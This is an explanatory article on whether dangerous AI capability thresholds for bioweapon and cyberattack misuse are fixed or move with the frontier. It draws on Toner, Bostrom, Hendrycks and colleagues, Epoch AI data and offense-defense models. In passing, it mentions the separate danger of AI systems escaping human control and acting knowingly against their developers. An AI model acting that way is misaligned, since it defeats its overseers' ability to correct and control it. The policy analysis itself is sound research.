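# Absolute versus relative capability thresholds for catastrophic AI misuse

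## What makes a danger threshold absolute or relative

A danger threshold is the point at which an AI model becomes so useful to someone who wants to cause mass harm that its availability is itself a serious risk. The harms usually considered are biological weapons and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, such as a power grid. An absolute threshold is a fixed level of capability, so a model that reaches it is dangerous even if better models exist. A relative threshold shifts as other models improve, because it is set by comparison with, for example, the best current models or those already available to anyone.

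The difference matters because AI models improve and get cheaper at the same time. Cheap models will eventually cross an absolute threshold, which stays fixed, and then almost anyone can have a dangerous model. But they may never cross a relative threshold, because it rises as the best models improve.

Misuse has a fairly narrow meaning here. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's safety plans, defines it as a user intentionally instructing an AI system to cause harm, against the developer's intent. This excludes accidents and AI systems that knowingly act against their developers.

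### The basic terms

A model's capability is what a competent person can get it to do. Ordinary users often get less from it, because developers monitor for abuse, restrict access and train models to refuse harmful requests. Most of these protections work only while the developer controls the model. Anyone can download, run and modify the parameters of an open-weight model (the numbers, learned in training, that determine its behaviour). A determined user can retrain it until it stops refusing, so an attacker has access to nearly everything it is capable of.

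The frontier is the set of the most capable AI models at a given date. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) points out that a British government definition first referred to "today's most advanced models" and later dropped "today's", which implies that the frontier changes as models improve. The paper's examples of frontier systems were GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini Ultra, and newer models are now far more capable than all three.

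Lag is the time between when a capability first appears at the frontier and when it appears in a cheaper or open-weight model. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that the best open-weight models have lagged by an average of four months since January 2026.

Uplift is how much a model raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task. Suppose 1 novice in 100 could complete some step of a weapons project alone, and 5 in 100 could do it with a model's help. The uplift would be four percentage points. Leading AI companies measure uplift in trials, typically by giving one group the model and withholding it from another.

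### Two kinds of target

Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, divided the aims of AI policy into "frontier targets" and "fixed-capability targets" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). A frontier target concerns whichever systems are the most advanced. For example, a government that wants to know how quickly AI is approaching human-level ability can concentrate on the few developers with the largest computing clusters. A fixed-capability target concerns any system at or above a set level of ability. Toner's examples are the ability to help a novice hack the US power grid or engineer smallpox in a garage.

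The two kinds of target behave differently because the cost of training the best model rises each year, while the cost of matching a level that somebody has already reached falls. The best model gets more expensive because it has to beat earlier ones, and developers get ahead partly by using more computing power. Matching a fixed level gets cheaper because chips and training methods improve and latecomers can copy what worked. Similarly, the world's fastest supercomputer has tended to get more expensive, while the price of any particular calculation has fallen steeply.

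The second movement is unusually quick with AI. According to Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, prices for a given level of performance are dropping faster than for any other transformative technology in history. Toner roughly estimates that a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later.

Toner illustrates the effect on control with an imagined history of nuclear weapons, in which a small bomb requires less and less uranium, at lower and lower enrichment. At first, inspectors can track large stocks of uranium and advanced enrichment plants. Eventually they have to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The regime becomes more invasive and less effective. Nuclear technology did not develop this way, but Toner thinks AI is doing so. Export controls on chips might limit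 how many players can build a frontier-scale cluster of several hundred thousand chips, but they are useless for stopping someone from stacking eight chips in a basement.

Toner classes bioweapons and infrastructure hacking as dangers that arise at a fixed level of capability. The argument does not extend to the separate danger of AI systems escaping human control, where Toner is much less confident that society can adapt.

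### Three questions that people run together

People apply the words "absolute" and "relative" to three different things, and two people who seem to disagree may be answering different questions.

Is a model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen equally dangerous when it is the best model in the world and when many much better ones exist? The answer depends on facts about pathogens, attackers and defenders, so choosing a definition can't settle it.

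Whether a threshold is absolute or relative also depends on the baseline of the risk assessment, because uplift is a difference from some starting point. Koessler and colleagues give a sample rule: the likelihood of cybercriminals using an AI system to cause a certain amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a certain number of percentage points. The assessor could measure that rise from a world of textbooks and search engines, which is a fixed baseline, or from the models already free to download, which is a moving one. Suppose that 1 novice in 100 succeeds without AI, 5 succeed with the models already available, and 6 succeed with a new model. The same new model adds five percentage points over the fixed baseline but only one point over the moving baseline, and this smaller figure is called marginal risk.

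Koessler and colleagues describe thresholds in AI regulation as predefined values above which extra safety measures become necessary. A rule can fix that value or let it move with the most advanced models. The European Union's AI Act fixes it, classifying a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic. A law could instead cover any model that can "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models", in the British wording, and the set of models it covered would then change without an amendment.

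A fixed compute threshold in a law does not guarantee a fixed level of capability. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train, which is above the European threshold. DeepSeek-V3.2, an open-weight model from late 2025, is far more capable but took about a fifth as many, which is below the threshold.

The answers to the three questions can come in any combination. A regulator might think that danger begins at a fixed level and still write a rule that follows the frontier, because the newest models are the ones nobody has tested yet. Koessler and colleagues recommend a mixture to companies. They want companies to decide first how much risk is acceptable, use that decision when setting capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on those thresholds, because risk estimates are still so unreliable. A company that followed this advice would work day to day with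 a fixed capability line, but it would have reason to redraw the line if the underlying risk changed, as it can when defences improve or other models come out.

### A worked example

The Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's score for general ability, can show how far apart absolute and relative thresholds are. The index combines results from many benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models. These results are hard to combine because old models took easy tests and new models take hard ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) solves this problem with a statistical model that places the capability of each AI model and the difficulty of each benchmark on a single scale. Educational testers do something similar when they compare candidates who sat different exams.

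Scores on the index are meaningful only when compared with each other, because Epoch AI set the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) and 150 to GPT-5 (2025). When the index launched, a five-point gain corresponded roughly to a doubling in the length of tasks a model could complete, measured by how long the tasks take a person.

The best score in November 2026 was 174, set by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on its release on November 9 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). The previous high was 169. Epoch AI estimated that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

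Now suppose that danger begins at 181. The frontier is seven points below that and gains 14 points a year, so it reaches 181 in about six months, in May 2027. Open-weight models are four months behind, so they reach it in September 2027, and from then on anyone can download a dangerous model.

Suppose instead that a model is dangerous only if it is within three points of the frontier. If the frontier rises 14 points a year, a follower that stays four months behind trails by about five points. It is outside the margin today and will still be outside it in ten years, however capable it has become. Both thresholds, the score of 181 and the three-point margin, are invented for the example, and nobody has shown that either corresponds to a real danger.

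| Date | Frontier | Follower four months behind | Is the follower dangerous if the line is 181? | Is it dangerous if the line is three points below the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2026 | 174 | 169 | No | No |
| May 2027 | 181 | 176 | No | No |
| September 2027 | 186 | 181 | Yes | No |
| September 2028 | 200 | 195 | Yes | No |

Suppose the frontier is at *F* points and rises by *r* points a year, while the follower is *L* years behind and so trails by *rL* points. If the danger threshold is absolute, at *D* points, the frontier crosses it after (*D* − *F*)/*r* years and the follower crosses it *L* years later. If the threshold is relative, so that the follower is dangerous when it is within *m* points of the frontier, the condition is *rL* ≤ *m*. This condition doesn't depend on time, so the follower is either always dangerous or never dangerous as long as the pace and the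 lag hold steady.

The pace of progress also affects the two results in opposite ways. Before reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem at length before answering) appeared in late 2024, the frontier was rising by only six points a year. At that rate, the frontier in the example would take 14 months rather than six to reach 181, which delays the absolute danger. But a four-month lag would then amount to only two points, which puts the follower inside the three-point margin and makes it dangerous under the relative rule.

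Under the relative rule as stated, the frontier model always counts as dangerous, because it is always within three points of itself. In March 2023, GPT-4 would have counted as dangerous with a score of about 126. Anyone who seriously held this view would presumably add a minimum level, which would be an absolute threshold alongside the relative one.

The real data are messier than the example. The record of 174 was well above the trend, which stood at about 168 in mid-November. From the trend line, the frontier would take about eleven months to reach 181. Epoch AI also measured an average gap of 8 points between open and closed models, while a four-month lag at 14 points a year gives only about five. The two figures would match if the frontier rose steadily, but it rises in jumps. A follower eight points behind would reach a fixed line nearly seven months after the frontier did. Under the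 relative rule, it would be further outside the margin than in the example.

The scale itself also shifts slightly, because Epoch AI recalculates every score as new results come in. A model's score can therefore change when the model has not. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reported a score of 166 for that model, and by November the score was 169, a difference as large as the whole margin in the example.

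A more serious limitation is that the index measures general ability, while a danger threshold would have to concern something more specific. Lee found GPT-6 Astra ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 in mathematics and behind it in software engineering. A highly specialised model can get a low score while being very capable in its own field. The lag also differs by field. In cybersecurity, the best open-weight model is six to seven months behind, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. A high score also doesn't guarantee competence outside tests. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried the two top-scoring models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and neither met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

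### The main positions

Toner holds that danger in biology and hacking begins at a fixed level of capability, that this level will inevitably become cheap to reach, and that society should use the time before then, which Toner calls an adaptation buffer, to prepare. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, whose proposal Toner was answering, also worry about models above a certain level of danger. But they argue that governments and companies should keep malicious actors away from such models indefinitely, by tracking advanced chips, guarding model weights and building in safeguards. Others hold that danger depends on how a model compares with the frontier, because defenders with the best model can hold off attackers with weaker ones. On the marginal-risk view, a model should be judged by what it adds to the models and other resources already available, so a model that might be a serious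 risk as the first of its kind might be only a small one if several similar models already existed.

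## The view that danger begins at a fixed level of capability

A power grid or a human body does not become harder to attack because a better AI model exists somewhere else. Suppose a model released in 2027 can guide a novice through making a contagious pathogen. In 2030 the same model will still give the same guidance, and the pathogen will infect people just as easily. The attacker has to overcome laboratory problems and other people's immune systems, and neither becomes a greater obstacle because the model has fallen far behind the frontier.

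Some uses of AI are contests between models. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, give the example of algorithmic trading, where a tiny speed advantage lets one trader profit before the others can. The best trading program of 2027 could be worthless in 2030. People who believe in an absolute threshold think mass-casualty attacks are mostly different, because the target is not another model and changes slowly.

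*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes how slowly societies can defend against some attacks or recover from them. The software that runs critical infrastructure can go unpatched for years or even decades, because the systems have to run without interruption or because the software's maker has gone out of business. If an attacker burned out a grid's transformers, replacing them could take years. A small release of a pathogen can grow into a pandemic because pathogens copy themselves, while cures take a long time to develop and many viruses still have none.

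### Earlier versions of the idea

The worry is older than language models. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, expressed it as a half-joking "Moore's law of mad science", named after the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. His law, quoted in *Is Moore’s Law for Mad Science Inevitable?*, is that the minimum IQ necessary to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months.

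Nobody measured that rate, but the joke contains a serious argument. Destruction stays as difficult as ever, but better tools do more of the work, so a person needs less ability. The number of people with enough ability can then grow much faster than the minimum falls. If the minimum were an IQ of 145, about 1 person in 740 would reach it. At Yudkowsky's rate of one point every 18 months, the minimum would fall to 130 after 22 and a half years, and about 1 person in 44 would reach it.

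The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the argument more fully in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which starts from an alternative history of nuclear weapons. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and a bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a battery, some glass and a piece of metal had been enough. Szilard could have tried to keep the discovery secret, but other physicists would have made it too. Governments could have closed physics departments or confiscated glass, but some people would still have kept or found the materials. Bostrom expects that many cities would have been destroyed by extortionists, people seeking revenge, and some who just wanted to see what would happen.

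Bostrom calls this scenario "easy nukes" and draws a general hypothesis from it. If technology keeps developing, it will at some point provide capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. That condition has three features:

- States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from carrying out illegal acts.
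- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems.
- People have very varied motives, and a few of them, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

Devastation here means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts over a decade.

This is an absolute threshold for technology as a whole, but its level depends on the weapon. Bostrom compares two projects that would each take five semi-skilled people a year. If the project produces one bulky nuclear device of a few kilotons, most cities would probably survive, because few groups would manage it and each would destroy only one place. If it produces a pathogen that can kill billions from a single release, Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably fall within a few years. So if an AI model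 made both projects equally easy, its help might be tolerable with the nuclear device but catastrophic with the pathogen.

Bostrom claims only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018), a reply to an earlier version of Bostrom's paper, the economist Robin Hanson doubted that technology is making mass destruction easier for small groups, and warned against relying too much on governance. The historical record gives some support to both. No non-state group is believed to have had nuclear weapons, and nobody has used one in war since 1945. But Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult behind the 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway, and Al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons. Some groups clearly want to cause mass harm, and these two lacked the means.

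### How a capability spreads

Pilz and colleagues explain why the means might become widely available in the case of AI. Their model begins with an investment of *i* dollars in computing power. Hardware turns the money into a number of computer operations, *b*, and algorithms turn the operations into a trained model with some level of performance:

*b* = *f*<sub>h</sub>(*i*)

performance = *f*<sub>a</sub>(*b*) = *f*<sub>a</sub>(*f*<sub>h</sub>(*i*))

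The function *f*<sub>h</sub> is the price performance of hardware, meaning how many operations a dollar buys. The function *f*<sub>a</sub> is algorithmic efficiency, meaning how good a model those operations can produce. Both improve over time, so the same investment buys a better model each year.

Progress moves the whole curve up and to the left on a graph of performance (vertical axis) against investment (horizontal axis). A given budget then buys more performance, which is the performance effect, and a given level of performance needs a smaller budget, which is the access effect. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The two effects always occur together because they are the same movement of the curve, measured vertically in one case and horizontally in the other.

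Pilz and colleagues assume that a model gains some "Capability X" once its performance passes a certain level. Performance here means a direct technical measure, such as how well a model predicts the next word, while a capability is something the model can do in the world, such as solving coding problems. At first, none of the three kinds of actor they follow can train a model that good. A large investor can after one round of improvement, a secondary actor, such as a small company with a moderate budget, can after the next, and finally an individual can.

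In a simple invented example, performance equals log<sub>10</sub>(*i*) + *t*, where *i* is the amount of money invested and *t* is the number of years that have passed, and Capability X needs a performance of 8. The investment needed to reach any given level of performance then falls tenfold each year.

| Year | Large investor ($100 million) | Secondary actor ($1 million) | Individual ($10,000) |
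|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| 2 | 10 | 8 | 6 |
| 4 | 12 | 10 | 8 |

The large investor stays two points ahead of the secondary actor and four ahead of the individual, so if danger depends on the distance from the leader, it has not changed in four years. If danger instead begins at a fixed level of 8, everyone in the table has become dangerous. Heim and Pilz add, in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, that by the time the secondary actor reaches X, the large investor may already have an even more dangerous Capability Y. On the absolute view, this is not reassuring, because X is still dangerous and Y will spread in the same way.

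The model makes three simplifying assumptions, which Pilz and colleagues later relax. One is that everyone's budget stays constant. In reality, the leaders have spent far more on each generation. GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million to train in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million. Higher spending widens the leader's advantage without delaying anyone else. If the large investor in the table spent $1 billion in year 2, its performance would be 11 instead of 10, and the individual would still reach 8 in year 4. Higher spending can also make a dangerous capability appear earlier, leaving more time before it reaches cheap models.

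Better algorithms also don't benefit everyone equally, because leading developers now publish much less about their methods. OpenAI described GPT-2's design and training data in 2019 but disclosed almost nothing comparable about GPT-4 in 2023. This secrecy slows the access effect, at least until other researchers find the same methods or employees take them to a new company.

The most important assumption is that people can only use models they have trained themselves. If a developer publishes a model's parameters, or a thief steals them, the individual may not need to wait until year 4. If training costs keep falling, they set a latest date for the spread of a capability, but a single release can make it spread years earlier.

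Steven Adler, who used to lead dangerous-capability testing at OpenAI, worried in *Are We Ready for a 'DeepSeek for Bioweapons'?* (2025) that a model capable of helping people make biological weapons would soon be free to download. Anthropic had just announced that it could not rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, would significantly help people with ordinary technical backgrounds make and use such weapons, and had added protections. Adler argued that when one company succeeds, others will soon follow, because the main ingredients are data and chips rather than secret techniques. The Chinese company DeepSeek had roughly matched OpenAI's o1 four months after OpenAI previewed it, and had made its model free to download. If a similar company matched Claude Opus 4 and released its model the same way, no one could enforce safeguards on the copies, and the developer would be outside American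 jurisdiction.

Adler was right about the speed. Open-weight models have long since passed Claude Opus 4 in general ability, but it is less clear how much danger spread with it. Anthropic had said only that it could not rule out that the model gave significant help, which is a weaker claim than finding that it did. Adler conceded that few people want to use biological weapons and that laboratory materials might be a bigger obstacle than knowledge, but thought it unwise to count on either.

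Large developers usually reach a capability first, but specialised biological models may be an exception. Pilz and colleagues warn that such models could be dangerous without being expensive. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, took about 10<sup>20</sup> operations to train, roughly a thousandth of what GPT-3 took. A small group might therefore develop a dangerous capability first, and society would not get the warning that a large developer's tests could have given.

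### From more actors to more attacks

The spread of a capability matters because more people might use it. Suppose, using invented numbers throughout, that a dangerous capability costs $100 million and gets ten times cheaper each year, as in the table above. Suppose also that 10 actors can afford it at first, 1,000 after two years and 100,000 after four, and that each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of carrying out a successful attack in any given year.

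If each of *N* actors independently has a chance *p* of success, the chance that all of them fail is (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>, so the chance of at least one successful attack is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>.

| Year | Cost of the capability | Actors who can afford it | Chance of at least one successful attack that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | 10 | 0.01% |
| 2 | $1 million | 1,000 | 1% |
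| 4 | $10,000 | 100,000 | 63% |

Capability and each actor's chance of success are the same in every row, so the whole increase comes from the number of actors. Bostrom reasons the same way about easy nukes. If any randomly chosen person has a small chance of wanting to destroy a city, a large enough group of people able to do it will almost certainly include some who try.

The 63% depends heavily on its assumptions, including that attackers succeed or fail independently. Suppose instead that all the attackers rely on the same method, which has a 1 in 10 chance of being sound. If it is sound, each attacker has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, and otherwise none of them can succeed. Each attacker's overall chance is still 1 in 100,000, but with 100,000 attackers the chance of at least one success is now about 10%. The average is still one successful attack a year, because there will be about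 ten if the method works. A shared point of failure therefore makes both a year without successful attacks and a year with many of them more likely. Imitation could also connect the attackers. Bostrom expects that after a first attack, many more people would think of doing the same.

The assumption of equal intent is also doubtful. The first ten actors would probably be governments and large companies, which have much to lose, so the example may overstate the early risk. It may also overstate the later risk. Yudkowsky (2006) remarked that few people would choose to destroy the world, and worried more about somebody doing it by mistake. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual. At exactly one in a million, a random group of 100,000 people would have about a 10% chance of including such a person, while the world's eight billion people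 would include about 8,000. The risk therefore depends heavily on whether the capability spreads beyond 100,000 people.

Bostrom thinks that halving the number of people with such motives would cut the risk from technologies like easy nukes by only 5 or 10%. Nobody knows whether devastating civilisation with a technology that does not exist yet would take one attacker, a hundred, or many thousands. If every tenfold range between 1 and 100,000 is equally likely, halving the number of attackers prevents disaster only when the number needed falls between the reduced total and the original one, which happens about 6% of the time.

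The weakest assumption is probably that all actors are equally skilled. A team that can spend $100 million can hire experts, while somebody with $10,000 usually can't. Suppose that the first 10 actors each have a 1 in 100,000 chance, the next 990 each have a 1 in 1 million chance, and the last 99,000 each have a 1 in 10 million chance. The risk in year 4 is then 1.1% instead of 63%, which is still about a hundred times the risk in year 0. A believer in the absolute threshold would reply that the dangerous capability is the ability to replace missing expertise, so the gap in skill should shrink as models get better at helping novices.

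Cheaper models don't reduce the other costs of an attack. If an attack also needs $1 million of laboratory work, its total cost falls from $101 million to $2 million in the first two years, but then only to $1.01 million in the next two. The number of actors who can afford it stays at about 1,000, and the yearly risk stays at about 1%, even if the model becomes free. These other costs offer less protection against cyberattacks, which need little physical equipment.

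More generally, the expected number of successful attacks is the number of actors multiplied by their average chance of success, so it rises whenever the number of actors grows faster than their chance of success falls. The direction of the argument is therefore more secure than any particular percentage, except where a separate cost or shortage limits the number of attackers.

### Whether to stop the spread

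If danger begins at a fixed level of capability, one natural response is to keep models above that level away from people who might misuse them. Hendrycks and colleagues propose that any technology with both peaceful and harmful uses should spread widely if it mainly helps defenders, but that governments should limit its spread if it mainly helps attackers and the harm could be catastrophic. They put AI for biological weapons and for attacks on infrastructure in the second group, for the reasons given at the start of this section, and add that an attacker needs to find only one overlooked weakness while a defender has to deal with all of them.

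Hendrycks and colleagues propose that governments treat advanced chips as they treat enriched uranium. Sellers would need licences that record where each chip goes, inspectors would check that it was still there, and chips could disable themselves after crossing a border without permission. Developers would protect the parameters of dangerous models from theft and build in safeguards to stop users from obtaining dangerous help. Hendrycks and colleagues think controlling chips would greatly limit what terrorists could do, because the computing power used to train a model correlates very closely with its results on standard tests.

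That correlation does not solve the problem of a fixed capability. Physics sets the amount of uranium that a bomb needs, and no design can reduce it to a few grams, but nothing comparable fixes the amount of computing that Capability X needs. In Pilz and colleagues' model, better algorithms reduce that amount every year. For example, DeepSeek-V3.2 outperforms GPT-4 although it took less computing to train. A government that knew the location of every large cluster could therefore miss a group that no longer needed one to reach Capability X.

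Toner accepts most of the reasoning behind the proposal: that AI could make catastrophic attacks much easier, that some people will attempt them, and that society can't yet reliably stop them. But Toner questions whether preventing access indefinitely is workable, and expects control to become more invasive and less effective as costs fall, as in the uranium analogy.

The invented numbers above show how this happens. Suppose a government wants to keep the yearly risk at 1%, which means no more than 1,000 actors can have the capability. It doesn't have to stop anyone in year 2, but in year 4 it has to stop 99% of the 100,000 actors who could afford the capability. If costs keep falling and the number of actors keeps growing at the same rate, then by year 6 the capability costs $100, 10 million actors can afford it, and the government has to stop 99.99% of them.

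Bostrom has described what such control might require in a scenario called the "High-tech Panopticon", where everybody wears a device with cameras and microphones, software checks the recordings for suspicious activity, and officers investigate. At about $140 per person per year, it would cost less than 1% of the world's economic output. Bostrom presents this as something that could protect a vulnerable world, and deliberately leaves aside most of the arguments against it. Toner's objection applies fully here, since a system that watches everyone endangers freedom even if it works.

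Cryptography is in some ways a better historical comparison than uranium, because it is also information that people can copy. Governments had a near-monopoly on advanced cryptography until the 1970s, partly because it needed expensive machines. Academic researchers then rediscovered and published methods that intelligence agencies had kept secret. By the 1990s ordinary personal computers could run them, and the American government's attempts to control them had largely collapsed by about 2000. The loss of control turned out well because encryption mainly protects people. If cheap computers had instead made it easier to break codes than to strengthen them, it would have exposed banks, governments and private citizens to constant attack. The history suggests that governments struggle to contain this kind of technology once it gets cheap, but we can't infer from it whether AI will mainly help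 attackers or defenders.

Toner supports some restrictions, including the existing practice of keeping the newest models private for a while. Toner also criticises opponents of control who think that showing control would fail settles the argument, because the danger would remain. Toner suspects that many supporters of nonproliferation really want a delay of a year or two, which is close to Toner's own position, although Hendrycks and colleagues are an exception among those supporters.

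A delay can be very valuable. If controls slowed the fall in cost from tenfold a year to about threefold, the capability in the example would take eight years to reach $10,000 instead of four. This would only postpone the risk unless somebody used the extra four years to prepare. Toner admits that even this might not be enough if AI advances very quickly or preparing proves too difficult. The case for nonproliferation is therefore strongest for weapons against which no preparation would help, and in those cases the controls would have to last.

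### Whether the level is really fixed

An obvious objection is that no level of capability is dangerous in itself, because the danger also depends on defences, so it is unclear in what sense the threshold is fixed. A model that can help someone spread a virus is less dangerous if everyone already has a vaccine, and a model that can break into old software is less dangerous once engineers have replaced that software.

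The level at which danger begins is fixed with respect to other models. Training a better model does not itself vaccinate anybody or replace any software. People may use the better model to do those things, but then their actions change the level. Bostrom also allows for such changes, saying that a vulnerability closes when protection becomes reasonably affordable and may stay open permanently if no protection is possible.

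The level can also fall. Cheaper DNA synthesis or better laboratory equipment could reduce the help an attacker needs from AI, much as in Yudkowsky's law. A model that is safe when it is released may not stay safe. Toner points out that new techniques could suddenly make models already widely available much better at hacking.

The objection becomes serious if defences improve quickly enough. In the earlier example on the Epoch Capabilities Index, open-weight models reached the danger level of 181 after 10 months. If defences raise the danger level by *d* points a year, a follower reaches it after (*D* − *F* + *rL*)/(*r* − *d*) years, with the other symbols as before. If *d* is 7, this takes 20 months instead of 10. If *d* is 14, the danger level rises as fast as the models' scores and the follower never reaches it.

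If defences improve as fast as cheap models do, an absolute threshold would behave just like a relative one. The absolute view therefore holds only if defences improve more slowly, which could be true of some targets but not others. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves note that frequently updated software, such as the Chrome browser, can be fairly resilient, while the systems that run power grids and water supplies may wait years for a patch. The same model could therefore be dangerous to a power grid but harmless to Chrome.

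## The view that danger depends on the distance from the best models

A capability can stop being dangerous if defenders fix everything it could exploit. Suppose a bank's engineers have searched their software with the best model of 2028 and repaired the flaws they found. An attacker who then searches the same software with a model from 2026 will probably find little that the engineers missed, even though the old model works as well as it ever did. On the relative view, a model usually becomes less dangerous in this way as it falls further behind the best models, because those models improve defences as well as attacks and defenders get them first.

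Defenders have advantages in such a contest. They can often use a new model before its developer releases it widely, they have the source code of their own systems, and one repair protects against every attacker who relied on the same flaw. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes a case from July 2025, when Google's Big Sleep agent found a critical flaw in SQLite, a widely used database engine. Only attackers had known about the flaw, and developers fixed it before anyone could exploit it.

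A lag of some months can also greatly change what an attacker can do. Woodward and Rogoyski report that British and American government institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from July 2026, on 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. In the most severe outcome, an attacker can make V8 run any code. The best closed models achieved this for 20 of the 41 vulnerabilities on average, and Kimi K3 achieved it for none.

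### The gap between attacker and defender

Let *a* be the capability of the attacker's model, and *d* the capability of the model that defenders used to protect the target. In its simplest form, the relative view is that the chance *p* of a successful attack depends only on the difference between them:

*p* = *g*(*a* − *d*)

Here *g* is any function that rises as the difference grows. If both sides gain ten points, the difference stays the same and so does the chance of success.

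For a numerical example, *g* can have the same form as the formula behind chess ratings:

*p* = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>(*d* − *a*)/5</sup>)

The 5 is an invented number. With it, an attack succeeds 50% of the time when the two sides are equal, 9% when the attacker is five points behind, and 91% when the attacker is five points ahead. The table applies the formula to the earlier example on the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which an open-weight model trails the frontier by about five points.

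| Date | Attacker's model | Chance of success if the defender always has the frontier model | Chance of success if defences stay as they were in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2026 | 169 | 9% | 9% |
| May 2027 | 176 | 9% | 72% |
| September 2027 | 181 | 9% | 96% |
| September 2028 | 195 | 9% | Over 99% |

The attacker's model gains 26 points in less than two years, but this makes no difference to a defender who keeps up with the best models. A defender who does not improve faces, in effect, an absolute threshold at about the level of the best model of November 2026.

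Most real defenders are somewhere in between. If the attacker is *L* years behind the frontier, the defender is *M* years behind it, and the frontier rises by *r* points a year, then:

*a* − *d* = *r*(*M* − *L*)

The risk is still flat over time, but its level depends on whether attackers or defenders adopt new models faster. An attacker four months behind the frontier has about a 25% chance of success against a defender who is two months behind, and about a 75% chance against one who is six months behind. Faster progress would push these chances further apart, to about 10% and 90% if the frontier rose twice as fast.

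The overall risk can also rise while each attacker's chance of success stays the same. In the last section's invented example, the yearly risk rose to 63% only because the number of attackers grew. Anyone who holds the relative view must therefore explain why more attackers would not mean more successful attacks. For software, at least part of the explanation is that attackers who rely on the same flaw all fail when somebody fixes it.

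*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) uses a gap of this kind to compare ways of releasing a model, with harm rising faster and faster as the gap widens. In its illustrative numbers, the gap starts at 0.05 and rises to 1.15 if only sophisticated attackers get a new capability. If defenders get it too, the gap depends on how many of them use it. It falls to 0.10 with the limited reach Commey assumes for controlled access, and to −0.35, below its starting value, with the full reach of an open release. Commey counts harm from opportunistic attackers separately, because a release affects them mainly by letting more of them try.

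### Whether only the gap matters

The balance between attack and defence may also change as both sides become more capable, even if the gap between them stays the same. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, studied what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more. They model a conflict with a contest success function, which gives the attacker's expected success when the attacker invests *A* and the defender invests *D*.

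One of Garfinkel and Dafoe's examples is a border wall. Walling off half the border is nearly useless because an invader can go around, so the second half of the wall adds far more protection than the first. In 1940 Germany avoided the Maginot Line, which fortified part of France's eastern border, by attacking where the line did not reach. Cost was a significant reason France had not extended it. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore think it plausible that France would have done better if both countries had had twice the resources.

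They find the same pattern in the search for zero days, which are software flaws that an attacker knows about and the defender does not. Suppose a system has *N* flaws, and each unit of effort is enough to find one. If the two sides search independently, the attacker's expected number of zero days is the number of flaws the attacker finds, multiplied by the share that the defender has missed:

expected zero days = min(*N*, *A*) × (*N* − min(*N*, *D*)) / *N*

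The table shows the results for a system with ten flaws.

| Attacker's effort | Zero days if the defender's effort is equal | Zero days if the defender's effort is two units higher |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| 7 | 2.1 | 0.7 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

At first, extra effort on both sides helps the attacker, because each side mostly finds flaws that the other has missed. Later it helps the defender, who by then has found most of the flaws and leaves the attacker few to exploit. Better AI tools have the same effect as more effort, so Garfinkel and Dafoe expect automated searching to favour attackers at first and defenders once it is good enough.

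This result counts against the simple formula. In the last column, the defender's lead is always two units, but the attacker's expected number of zero days rises from 0.7 to 1.6 before falling to zero. A constant lag would therefore not keep the risk flat, and might allow a dangerous period before a safe one.

The relative view can be defended by dropping the assumption that the two sides search independently. If the stronger side finds everything the weaker side finds and more, an attacker who is behind has no zero days, and one who is ahead has exactly *A* − *D*. So the view depends on how much the discoveries of strong and weak models overlap. The security researcher Eric Rescorla argued in 2005 that attackers are unlikely to have found the flaws that defenders find, and the most sophisticated study that Garfinkel and Dafoe knew of supported his claim but did not settle the question. But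 the argument and the study both came before AI could find many flaws on its own. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that the discoveries of highly optimised tools might overlap more than people's do, which would help defenders.

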